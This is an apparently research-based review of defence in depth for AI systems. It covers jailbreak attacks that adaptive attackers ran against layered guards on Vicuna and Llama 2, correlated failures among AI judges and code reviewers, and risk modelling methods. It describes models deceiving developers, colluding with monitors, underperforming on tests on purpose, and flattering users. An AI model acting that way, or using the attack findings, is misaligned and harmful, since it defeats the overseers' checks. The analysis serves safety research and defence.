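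Much of the agreement came from case difficulty, because some kinds of harmful reply were easier to get from Vicuna than others, whichever check was used. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often the unprotected model failed on each subject, the average φ among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explained 71% of the association. A second method, based on a statistical model of difficulty, gave a share of 83%.

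On Llama 2, the same adjustment lowered the average φ by 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187. The percentage reduction therefore depends on the model under attack. Other conditions common to every test, such as the automated grader, may explain some of the remaining 0.187.

The likelihood filter gave the guard almost no backup, although the φ between their failures was only about 0.11. The guard failed on 3% of subjects and the filter on 72%, and at those rates φ cannot exceed about 0.11. Pairs that included the guard had a φ of 0.01 to 0.11, and values this low do not by themselves show that the layers failed independently.

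### Missing the same prompt

To compare the checks on the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from the attacks on Vicuna and gave all of them to every check, and also to Vicuna with no check.

The failures of the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe were perfectly correlated (φ = 1) because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on exactly what Vicuna wrote. Without the comparison to the unprotected model, this correlation would have looked like a serious shared flaw. Of the 800 prompts, the anomaly filter blocked 7, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, and the guard blocked 786.

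On Llama 2, the number of prompts a check blocked was a poor guide to its value. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but nearly all of those attacks would have failed anyway, so attacks succeeded on almost the same prompts as with no check (φ = 0.97). The anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those attacks would have succeeded, and φ fell to 0.52.

Testing both setups on the same prompts can also correct a misleading result from separate attacks. Attacks succeeded on 15% of subjects against unprotected Llama 2 and on 50% against Llama 2 with the perturbation vote. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the prompts from the attacks on the protected model to the unprotected one, 42% succeeded, compared with 53% with the vote. Most of the increase came from better prompts, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

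### Attacks on the whole stack

When each check is tested separately, the share of subjects on which the attacker beat every check gives a simple prediction of how often the attacker will beat the whole stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the results of direct attacks on the stack.

| Stack | Predicted from separate tests | Measured | Best single check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
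| Vicuna, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 2, all seven layers | 0.3% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 2, without the guard | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

With the guard in place, failures were too rare for a useful comparison. Without it, the stack failed more often than predicted on both models, even though the prediction allows for checks that fail on the same subjects. Treating the checks as independent and multiplying their six failure rates on Vicuna would have given a failure rate of 14%.

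On Vicuna, the six layers together still had a lower failure rate than the best single layer, at 57% compared with 65%. On Llama 2, they did no better than the refusal prompt alone. Four pairs of checks on Vicuna also failed about as often as the stronger check in each pair.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between layers, but luck in the attacks probably explains part of it. The prediction counts a subject only if six separate attacks all succeeded on it, so one unlucky attack makes the stack look safe for that subject.

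The same thing happens with no checks at all. Two attacks on unprotected Vicuna each succeed on 74% of subjects. With φ at 0.62, both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

or 67% of subjects, although nothing protects the model and its true failure rate is still 74%. The likelihood and anomaly filters show a gap of the same size. The prediction for that pair was 65% and the measured rate was 72%, yet the two filters blocked almost none of the attacker's prompts and had little opportunity to interact. With six attacks instead of two, there are more chances for bad luck to lower the prediction.

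Whatever the cause of the error, combining the separate results made both six-layer stacks look safer than they were.

### False refusals and interaction between layers

False refusals give clearer evidence of interaction between layers, because nobody was searching for prompts that would succeed. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a harmless prompt as refused if a check blocked it or the model declined to answer.

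When each of the seven checks was tested alone on Vicuna, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one check. Since any layer can veto a prompt, the full stack was expected to refuse 60%. It refused 83%, including all 60 of those prompts and 23 that no check had refused alone.

The extra refusals are possible because two of the layers change the text the model reads. The refusal prompt adds to the model's instructions, and the perturbation vote replaces the user's prompt with altered copies. The model might answer a harmless question under either change alone but refuse it when it receives a damaged copy along with encouragement to refuse. These changes also affect the probes, which read the model's internal activity as it processes the text, so a threshold that suits the original prompt may not work for the altered one.

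The results don't show which combination of layers caused most of the extra refusals. Extra refusals occurred even without the guard, when the stack refused 82% of harmless prompts instead of the predicted 56%.

The usual formula for independent false alarms gives a refusal rate of 81%, which is close to the measured 83% only by coincidence. The checks often refused the same harmless prompts, and this overlap lowers the expected rate to 60%. Interaction between the checks raised the actual rate to 83%. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, chosen because models tend to refuse them, the separate tests predicted a rate of 90%, but the stack refused 398 (99.5%).

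Thresholds that fit the benchmark poorly also contributed to the refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filters and probes to block about 1% of ordinary instructions. At that setting, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful ones much more closely than ordinary instructions do. Tuning the checks on prompts like those would have avoided some of these refusals, but would probably have let more attacks through.

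A stack with many layers doesn't have to refuse this much. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, assembled three stacks chosen partly to preserve the quality of ordinary answers. They tested the stacks on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which refused none of 250 harmless prompts when unprotected. With the stacks in place, the models refused between 1.2% and 8.0% of the prompts. The largest stack, which combined five guards with a layer that modifies the prompt, refused about 8%.

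The two studies used different harmless prompts, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the gap between the figures is too large to ignore. Choosing layers for their effect on ordinary users seems to matter more than the number of layers. The same stacks reduced successful attacks by 85% to 100%, but Luo and Han chose attacks that had worked against unprotected models, so an attacker who adapted to the stack might do better. They also warn that a layer that changes the prompt may affect the guards that inspect the output.

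### Old models, few runs and one strong check

Vicuna and Llama 2 are small models from 2023, and current models behave very differently. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested only single prompts, so their results don't cover long conversations or attacks hidden in documents that an agent reads.

Each attack was also run only three times. After two runs on Llama 2, the baseline φ was 0.50 and no pair of checks exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. The third run lowered the average to 0.30, with individual comparisons ranging from 0.17 to 0.50, and the results no longer seemed to confirm it. Attacks on Llama 2 succeeded so rarely that a few subjects could change φ substantially.

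The automated grader was a smaller source of error. When it graded the same replies again, φ between the two sets of verdicts averaged 0.93. One researcher also labelled 618 replies by hand, mostly ones where the grader had been inconsistent or had declined to answer. Using these labels lowered the baseline on Vicuna to 0.59, and again no pair of checks stood out.

The guard poses a different problem because it fails on only three subjects in 100, which gives very little information about when it fails together with other checks. The method therefore works best on weak checks, although developers most need to know about strong ones.

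The guard's strength also depended on the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the tests on Vicuna with a different kind of adaptive attacker that made about a thirtieth as many attempts. It did worse against every other check, as expected with so few attempts, but it got past the guard on 19% of subjects, compared with 3% for the original attacker. A developer who had tested only the original attacker would have overestimated the guard, which was the only layer that mattered. With both attackers, no pair was distinguishable from the baseline.

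### Comparison with the agent-action study

Yang found clear differences between pairs of checks, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed could not single out any pair. The results are compatible, because the studies measured different things:

| | Yang | Alotaibi and Ahmed |
|---|---|---|
| Material | A fixed set of agent actions | Prompts that an attacker adapted to each check |
| Effect of one check on another | None, since all of them only read the action | Two of the seven change what the model or other checks receive |
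| Main use of φ | Whether two checks miss the same action | Whether two checks fail on the same subject under separate attacks |
| Strength of the checks | Most missed between 10% and 17% of dangerous actions | Six of seven stopped few attacks on Vicuna |

Yang reports that the φ values for pairs of language models reproduce the range of 0.30 to 0.75 found for chatbot checks. That range comes from the first version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper, from August 2026. They published a substantially revised version in November, after Yang's paper had appeared.

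The first version had no baseline from repeated attacks on an unprotected model. It treated the range as a measure of how much the checks fail together, though it warned that differences in difficulty could explain most of the range. With the baseline, the revised version no longer attributes the correlations to particular pairs of checks. It also reports that an earlier version let separate attacks share the same random choices, so two checks that did nothing could appear to fail together only because they had faced almost the same attack.

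The result for the six-layer stack also changed direction. In the first version, separate tests predicted that attacks on Vicuna would succeed on 19% of subjects, but direct attacks on the stack never succeeded, so the prediction was too pessimistic. In the revised version, it was too optimistic. The versions set the thresholds and ran the attacks differently, so the reversal has no single known cause.

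These revisions don't affect Yang's measurements, but they weaken the comparison. Even the original range described weakness on the same subjects, while Yang measured misses on the same action. The example with ten subjects showed that these can be completely different, so similar values of φ don't amount to a replication. The 0.30 threshold for the φ-based test of independence that Yang rejected also came from the bottom of the original range.

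Yang, following the first version, advises choosing layers that work in different ways and then testing the assembled stack. The revised version no longer supports using φ to choose the layers, since its figures could not identify which checks were close substitutes. Yang's results still give some reason to pair rules with a language model when the rules suit the task. Alotaibi and Ahmed still recommend testing the assembled stack, and their false-refusal results are the best evidence for doing so.

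How much testing a stack needs depends on what its layers do. If the layers only read the input, a developer can collect each layer's results on the same cases and count the joint misses, as Yang did. If any layer rewrites the prompt or changes the model's instructions, the developer has to run the layers together to learn what they will block.

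## Causes that can defeat several stages at once

Testing a full stack of safeguards reveals shared failures only if the testers can produce the hazard. They can write thousands of harmful prompts, but they can't create on demand a model far more capable than today's, or one that has deceived its developers throughout training. For such hazards, researchers have to reason about which safeguards would fail together. The errors that language models share and the habits of the organisations that build them can also make safeguards fail together, but these causes are easier to study.

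### Seven methods and seven conditions

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examine seven methods for making AI systems behave as people intend:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the student will outperform its teacher.
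- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** developers find the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then alter them. Circuit breaking is one form.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result, then repeat the process.

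Dung and Mai then list seven conditions and judge whether each method would have a non-negligible chance of failing under each one.

| Condition | Methods that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the method's cost, or "safety tax" | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
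| Models begin pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Something triggers emergent misalignment | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
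| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training take little extra effort because they fit the usual training process, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. All three start with a model that has already learned a great deal, so it may already tend to deceive or have the internal patterns behind emergent misalignment. They also depend on raters recognising good work, which gets harder as models become more capable than their raters. Finally, they rely on the model applying what it learned to new situations.

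The other two share every weakness that the table lists for human feedback. Adding them to human feedback therefore covers no further condition, although they might still catch some individual failures. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which human feedback, training on good examples and training against attacks all failed to remove the same backdoor.

Debate and representation engineering have more complementary weaknesses. Debate might expose a deceptive model, because its opponent is rewarded for revealing the deception, and mathematical results show that honest strategies can win under idealised assumptions. Representation engineering doesn't depend on a rater or a second AI system, so it is less affected by collusion and the difficulty of judging work. Dung and Mai conclude that using both could prevent almost all the failures they consider, if developers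 can make the two methods work together.

Debate and representation engineering provide limited backup for each other. Of the two, Dung and Mai expect only representation engineering to hold up under extreme abilities, collusion, emergent misalignment or difficulty of judging, and only debate to hold up under early deception. Both may fail if models generalise dangerously.

### What the table can support

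The entries are judgements based on argument, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They don't estimate how likely each condition is or how often a method would fail under it. Two methods can share a weakness and still fail on different occasions.

For example, suppose early deception has a 10% chance of arising, and each of two methods fails 1% of the time without it. If each method independently fails 30% of the time when deception arises, one method alone fails 3.9% of the time overall, and both fail together 0.9% of the time. If each fails 90% of the time under deception, those overall rates rise to 9.9% and 8.1%. Adding the second method prevents 77% of failures in the first case but only 18% in the second, although the table entries would be the same for both.

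Some entries also contradict the written analysis. The table treats iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write that it may be prone to both. They call extreme capability a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table has a question mark. Their discussion lists dangerous generalisation among the weaknesses of debate that representation engineering doesn't share, although the table and their earlier explanation count it as a weakness of both. The version published in July 2026 has the same conflicts as the October 2025 preprint. If the text is right about iterated amplification, that method has four weaknesses instead of two, which undermines their claim that it has among the fewest.

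Representation engineering looks strong partly because the table has no column for retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that even further training on Wikipedia undid circuit breaking. Emergent misalignment comes from further training, so a developer might have to reapply representation engineering after each round of training to get the protection the table implies.

Dung and Mai leave out evaluation and monitoring, which they regard as promising additions. Some of the same conditions would also affect those stages. A model that pretends to be aligned may behave well in a release test, and an AI monitor might collude with the model it watches. But a filter on training text runs before the new model exists, so that model can't deceive it, and a fixed rule that blocks certain commands can't collude with the model. The table is therefore better evidence against relying on several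 similar training methods than against defence in depth across the whole pipeline.

### When related models write, review and test the same work

Software developers now use AI models to write code, defend it and attack it in tests. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem argues that models in these roles may fail together because they share a "generative substrate", meaning everything upstream that shapes a model's errors. A model that tends to write a certain flaw has probably learned to treat it as normal code, so a related model may not flag the flaw in review or test for it.

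Ghanem divides the substrate into six parts: training data, model lineage, training procedure and vendor, tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard the check applies. Buying a reviewer model from another company changes the vendor and perhaps the lineage, but both models may still have learned from the same public code.

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, requires an independent checker to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. However, the developer and the checker could meet all three requirements and still license the same AI model, so a flaw in that model could affect both.

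Ghanem therefore proposes measuring independence for each pair of builder and checker with a coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = miss rate on the builder's own flaws / miss rate on flaws planted independently

A ρ of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ρ means that the reviewer is more likely to miss that builder's flaws than planted ones. Suppose that 10% of a builder's programs have a flaw, and that the reviewer misses 20% of planted flaws but 50% of the builder's. Then ρ is 2.5, and 5% of programs pass review with a flaw, compared with the 2% expected under independence.

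A high ρ could also mean that the planted flaws were easier to find. A developer could test this by giving the same flaws to unrelated reviewers. If those reviewers also miss the builder's flaws more often than the planted ones, the builder's flaws are probably just harder to find. Ghanem's proposed experiment would allow this comparison, since it varies both the builder and the checker. But Ghanem has not run it, and presents the claim that all three roles fail together as a hypothesis.

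A faulty program can weaken the tests meant to check it if a model sees the program before writing them. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models write programs and tests, and kept only the faulty programs whose faults were fairly hard to expose. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote before any code. The same model did both jobs in each case, so much of the shared failure came from seeing the code, which writing the tests first avoids.

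Models also tend to overlook errors in their own output that they would correct in text from elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured this blind spot at 64.5% on average and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. However, asking models to review their output can help. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable, and they recognised the problem in 70. Every program was vulnerable, so a reviewer that objected to everything would have scored 100%.

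Current models still review code poorly when some of the programs are correct. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models each review 2,180 programs, half of which were wrong because they relied on a mistaken assumption. Lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. Strict reviewers, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct programs. None was accurate enough to serve as the check, whichever model had written the code.

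Adding a different model may help, but it is hard to tell whether any gain comes from the model being different or from it being a better reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two reviews by that model, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by another company's model raised the share to 56.7%. That mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer.

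Giving checkers different evidence may matter more than using different models. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which models approved 62.9% of risky proposals when they voted on the same evidence and 22.9% when they had independent sources. The reported effect of separate sources was 40.9 percentage points, and that of different models was 11.3. This agrees with Bu and colleagues' finding that an inspecting agent needs access to the original problem.

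### Correlated errors across language models

The limited benefit from changing models fits with larger studies of model errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

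When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and other shared features. In one pair with no publicly known connection, the models gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. These figures measure agreement only when both models are wrong, whereas φ also depends on how often they are wrong together. The distinction disappears for a check with only two possible verdicts, because two wrong verdicts are always the same.

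*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of model similarity that corrects for accuracy. The measure is two models' agreement above chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

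Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). A developer who uses a related model as the judge in a release test could therefore overestimate how well the new model behaves.

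Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. To summarise how much n judges add to one another, they use

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average φ)

This differs from Yang's equivalent layers, because it measures how precisely the group's average error is known and doesn't predict the joint miss rate.

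| Judges | Average accuracy | Average φ | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Although GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Adjusting for difficulty, measured by the open-weight models' errors, barely changed the correlation among the leading models. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three judges were wrong 29% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors (φ) was 0.60. With those figures, a second judge would catch only about 28% of the first one's errors.

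The average φ between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07, which is why the group of eleven has the highest effective number. But the group's majority vote was less accurate than the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok, because the open-weight models were often wrong.

If the average φ stays the same as judges are added, the effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/φ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average φ was 0.39, so an unlimited panel of such judges would be worth about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

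Voting also helps little in other tasks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that a vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best model alone reached 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. With so many models, some of those correct answers could be luck, but the result shows that a shared error seldom affects every model. A veto rule could act on a single correct objection that a majority would outvote, but it would also raise more false alarms.

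### Causes outside the model

A developer could use unrelated models at every stage and still leave the same gap in each. For instance, a team that assumes people will ask for dangerous information in English might build an English text filter, train refusals on English requests, test the model in English and tune the classifier on English conversations. A request in another language may get past all of these checks for the same reason.

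A team's assumptions can affect all four stages if the same people design all the checks, or if the designers share the same view of the threat. Outside testers help only if they don't start from the team's list of attacks. Ghanem similarly warns that human reviewers may lose their independence if they see a machine's verdict before forming their own, and suggests recording the reviewers' judgement first. Outside testers could likewise write their own list of attacks before seeing the team's.

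Stages that share one definition of harm can also fail together. If the written policy omits a dangerous substance, the filter may keep documents about it, safety training may include no examples of refusing requests about it, the evaluation may not test for it and the classifier may let it through. Every check can work as specified and still miss the hazard. Ron and colleagues found a similar problem in software when they traced most of the errors in programs from five coding tools to weaknesses in the specification that all the tools had received.

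The omission sets a floor on the joint miss rate, like the one in the beta-factor model. Suppose that four checks each miss 10% of the hazards covered by the policy, independently of one another, and that the policy omits 2% of all hazards. All four would miss 0.01% of hazards if the policy were complete, but the omission raises that to about 2.01%, and adding more checks based on the same policy can't bring it below 2%. If two of the checks instead use a separate policy that independently omits 2% of hazards, the joint miss rate falls to about 0.09%.

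Two groups of experts would probably overlook some of the same hazards, so the real benefit would be smaller. Under a veto rule, checks that use different definitions of harm will also block more harmless cases. A developer could keep one policy for training and live classifiers but have another group write the definition used in evaluation, where a disagreement leads to a discussion instead of a refused request. Ghanem argues that someone with authority over the specification must settle such disagreements, since checking work against a specification doesn't show whether the specification is right.

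Release pressure can weaken checks that would otherwise have caught a hazard. A team in a hurry may filter less text, shorten safety training, run fewer tests and loosen the classifier to avoid annoying users. Dung and Mai describe a similar problem, the safety tax, in which the incentive to skip a safeguard grows the more money it costs or the more it reduces performance. They suggest that publicly funded projects might be better able to afford expensive methods, since private developers risk falling behind their competitors.

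At a release gate, pressure mainly affects whether anyone acts on a warning. OpenAI, for example, launched a GPT-4o update that flattered users despite its testers' unease. Suppose that two tests each reveal 90% of hazards, and that managers act on a bad result 90% of the time. Each gate then misses 19% of hazards. If detection and action are independent at the two gates, both gates miss 3.6% of hazards. If a single decision made under deadline pressure determines whether the company acts on either result, both miss 10.9%, even though the tests are still independent.

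More tests would not remove that shared cause. A developer could set thresholds in advance and give the power to stop a release to someone who doesn't report to the product team and whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date. The managerial and financial independence described in IEEE 1012 is useful here, though it can't guarantee that two AI models make different errors.

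## Estimating a whole pipeline and deciding where to improve it

A developer who knows that several checks share a weakness still has to estimate how much risk remains and decide what to improve first. The nuclear and chemical industries have standard methods for both, and these also apply to AI pipelines, though good figures are much harder to find.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes. If any one of several causes is enough to produce the accident, they meet at an OR gate, a series structure. If the accident needs all of them, they meet at an AND gate, a parallel structure. An event tree works forwards from a first event and branches at each safeguard according to whether it succeeds or fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to the Reactor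 Safety Study, a 1975 US report on nuclear power.

Suppose that people send a chatbot 1,000 requests a year for help with writing a computer worm. With invented numbers, the event tree looks like this:

| Step | Requests reaching it | End here | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Refusal by the model | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Output classifier | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Whether the answer works | 20 | 15 | 5 |

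Five people a year get a working worm. Each row needs a conditional probability, the chance of failure among requests that got that far. The model might refuse 90% of harmful requests overall but only 60% of those that got past the input classifier, because these are better disguised. The output classifier might miss 20% of harmful answers in its own tests but 50% of those that reach it in the pipeline. Multiplying the rates from separate tests would give 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5 working worms a year, a tenth of the true figure.

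A fault tree for the same accident helps to find other routes to it. For example, a server fault might send 1% of requests, or ten a year, straight to the model, past both classifiers. The model would answer one of the ten, and one answer in four would work, which adds 0.25 worms a year to the 5 from the main route. But if better classifiers cut the main route to 0.5, the server fault would cause a third of the remaining harm.

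Analysts look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident. If a cut set contains only one failure, the part that fails has no backup.

### What counts as an independent layer

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) is a quicker method that chemical companies developed in the 1990s. An analyst estimates how often a dangerous event begins, multiplies that frequency by the chance that each protective layer fails when needed, and compares the result with a target. If a cooling pump fails once in 10 years, one layer fails 1 time in 10, and a second layer fails 1 time in 100, an accident happens about once in 10,000 years. A plant with a target of once in 100,000 years needs another layer that fails at most 1 time in 10.

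This multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, so LOPA has strict rules about which layers an analyst may count. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers defines an independent protection layer as a device, system or action that can stop the accident regardless of what started it or what any other layer does. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) adds that a layer must work without help from any other protective measure, and that the plant must have documents to prove it.

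*Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), co-written by two of the method's originators, reports that some companies break these rules by counting a safety system with two sensors, two valves and one shared logic unit as two systems. This makes the failure rate look lower because the calculation ignores the shared unit. Analysts also can't count the same work group, such as one shift of operators, twice in one scenario. If the layers are not independent, analysts need a fault tree or an event tree instead of LOPA.

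A layer's failure rate also depends on anything that could disable the layer. Several companies found that their pressure relief valves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But staff had left the adjacent shut-off valves, which were tagged as sealed open, closed 1% to 4% of the time. An industry guideline therefore set the failure rate of this arrangement at 10%, unless the site either installs something more reliable or audits its shut-off valves and finds an error rate below 0.5%.

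Few AI checks would pass these tests. An input classifier and an output classifier built on the same language model resemble the two valves with one logic unit. A safety team that both interprets the test results and approves the release would count as one check. If the hazard is a model that deceives its developers, a second copy of that model can't count as an independent monitor, because it shares the cause of the hazard. The rule about boundaries also matters, because a classifier that misses 1% of harmful requests in tests, but is switched off for 2% of traffic due to outages and customer exemptions, misses about 3% in practice.

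LOPA also requires plants to maintain their layers and record how they perform. Bridges and colleagues count a near miss whenever a hazard reaches the last one or two layers or staff find a layer in a failed state. They think plants should report 20 to 100 near misses for every loss, but plants actually report about two. AI developers could keep a similar log of harmful requests that only the final check stopped, which would show how often the earlier checks all miss the same request.

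### Shared causes in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network can include both kinds of tree and add causes that several branches share. Each node in the diagram is an event with a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses such networks to estimate the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. It multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. To estimate the chance of success, it breaks the attack into steps. The attacker must complete every step, so the steps are in series for the attacker and defences at different steps are in parallel for the defender.

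Experts give a best guess and a range for each figure, discuss the results and then revise their estimates. A computer draws values from these ranges many times to produce a spread of possible outcomes. Each draw uses only one expert's figures, so if an expert is optimistic about several steps, the draw reflects that optimism at all of them.

If several steps depend on one cause, such as the attacker's skill, the network can give them a common parent node. Murray and colleagues expect one shared cause, under-elicitation, to dominate all other parameters once models include it. Under-elicitation happens when tests fail to reveal everything an AI model can do, either because the testers made too little effort or because the model underperformed on purpose.

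In another invented example, a developer uses the same tests to decide whether to release a model and how strictly to set its runtime classifier. There is a 10% chance that the tests underestimate the model.

| State of the tests | Probability | Release gate misses | Classifier misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Too low | 10% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Overall | | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.2% |

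Multiplying the overall miss rates gives 1.2%, less than a third of the true figure. The developer can also use the network to infer causes from evidence. If a hazard gets past the release gate and the developer finds out, the chance that the test results were too low rises from 10% to 64%, which is a good reason to tighten the classifier immediately.

The published method doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers. It also omits the "leak" term that analysts often add for unmodelled routes to harm. If the modelled routes have a 0.5% chance of causing harm and the unmodelled routes have a 1% chance, the total risk is about three times the estimate.

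Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review catches bad figures. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test used only one reviewer, in a field with many past attacks to compare with. The full process is also slow, since a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

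### What a safety case adds

A risk estimate is only useful if its assumptions hold. A safety case, a structured argument that OpenAI now requires for research jobs that run AI agents, states these assumptions explicitly. For the chatbot, they might be that the model in use is the one the developer tested, that all traffic passes through the classifiers and that the list of hazards is reasonably complete. Jackson and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary, since a risk model can supply the probabilities and a safety case can organise them into an argument for or against deployment.

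If the conclusion of a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the argument has only about a 60% chance of being sound. Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim, and that simple ways of combining the claims often assume independence without justification. A developer can strengthen the argument by finding a second line of evidence for the weakest claim, which adds a parallel branch.

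### Three guarantees that must all hold

When every part has to work, an estimate can be too low or too high depending on how failures overlap. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* gives an example with a care-home robot that a language model controls. A caregiver asks it to visit three residents, check on them and bring water if they need it. The task is safe only if three guarantees hold:

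- **Plan:** the robot's plan follows the instructions and the rules of the home. This holds with probability 0.95.
- **Surroundings:** the robot acts only in conditions it has approval for. This holds with probability 0.90.
- **Movement:** the robot avoids collisions and excessive force. This holds with probability 0.92.

The probabilities are illustrative. If the guarantees fail independently, all three hold with probability 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.787.

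Without that assumption, the reliability depends on how much the failures overlap. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks, the plan fails on 50, the surroundings guarantee on 100 and the movement guarantee on 80. If no two failures fall on the same task, 230 tasks are unsafe and the reliability is 0.77. If the failures overlap as much as possible, only 100 tasks are unsafe and the reliability is 0.90. The true figure must be between these two. Overlap makes this pipeline more reliable, whereas it makes a stack of backup checks less reliable.

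The paper gives several other figures, and one has the wrong label:

| Figure | Information used | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.770 | The three separate probabilities | Lower bound |
| 0.787 | The same, plus independence | Exact if the guarantees are independent |
| 0.830 | Each pair fails together on 2% of tasks | Upper bound, though the paper calls it a lower bound |
| 0.826 | The same, plus all three fail together on 0.4% | Exact |
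| 0.857 | Different conditional probabilities | Exact, but for a different system |

We get 0.830 by subtracting all 230 failures from 1,000 tasks and adding back the 60 pairs that this counts twice. But a task on which all three guarantees fail is subtracted three times and added back three times, so it is wrongly counted as safe. Up to 2% of tasks could fail all three guarantees, so the reliability based on the pair figures is between 0.81 and 0.83.

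The mistake gets worse as failures overlap more. If each pair fails together on 3% of tasks, the paper's formula gives 0.86. But the plan fails on only 50 of 1,000 tasks, and each of the other two guarantees also fails on 30 of those 50, so all three must fail together on at least 10. The true reliability must therefore be between 0.83 and 0.85.

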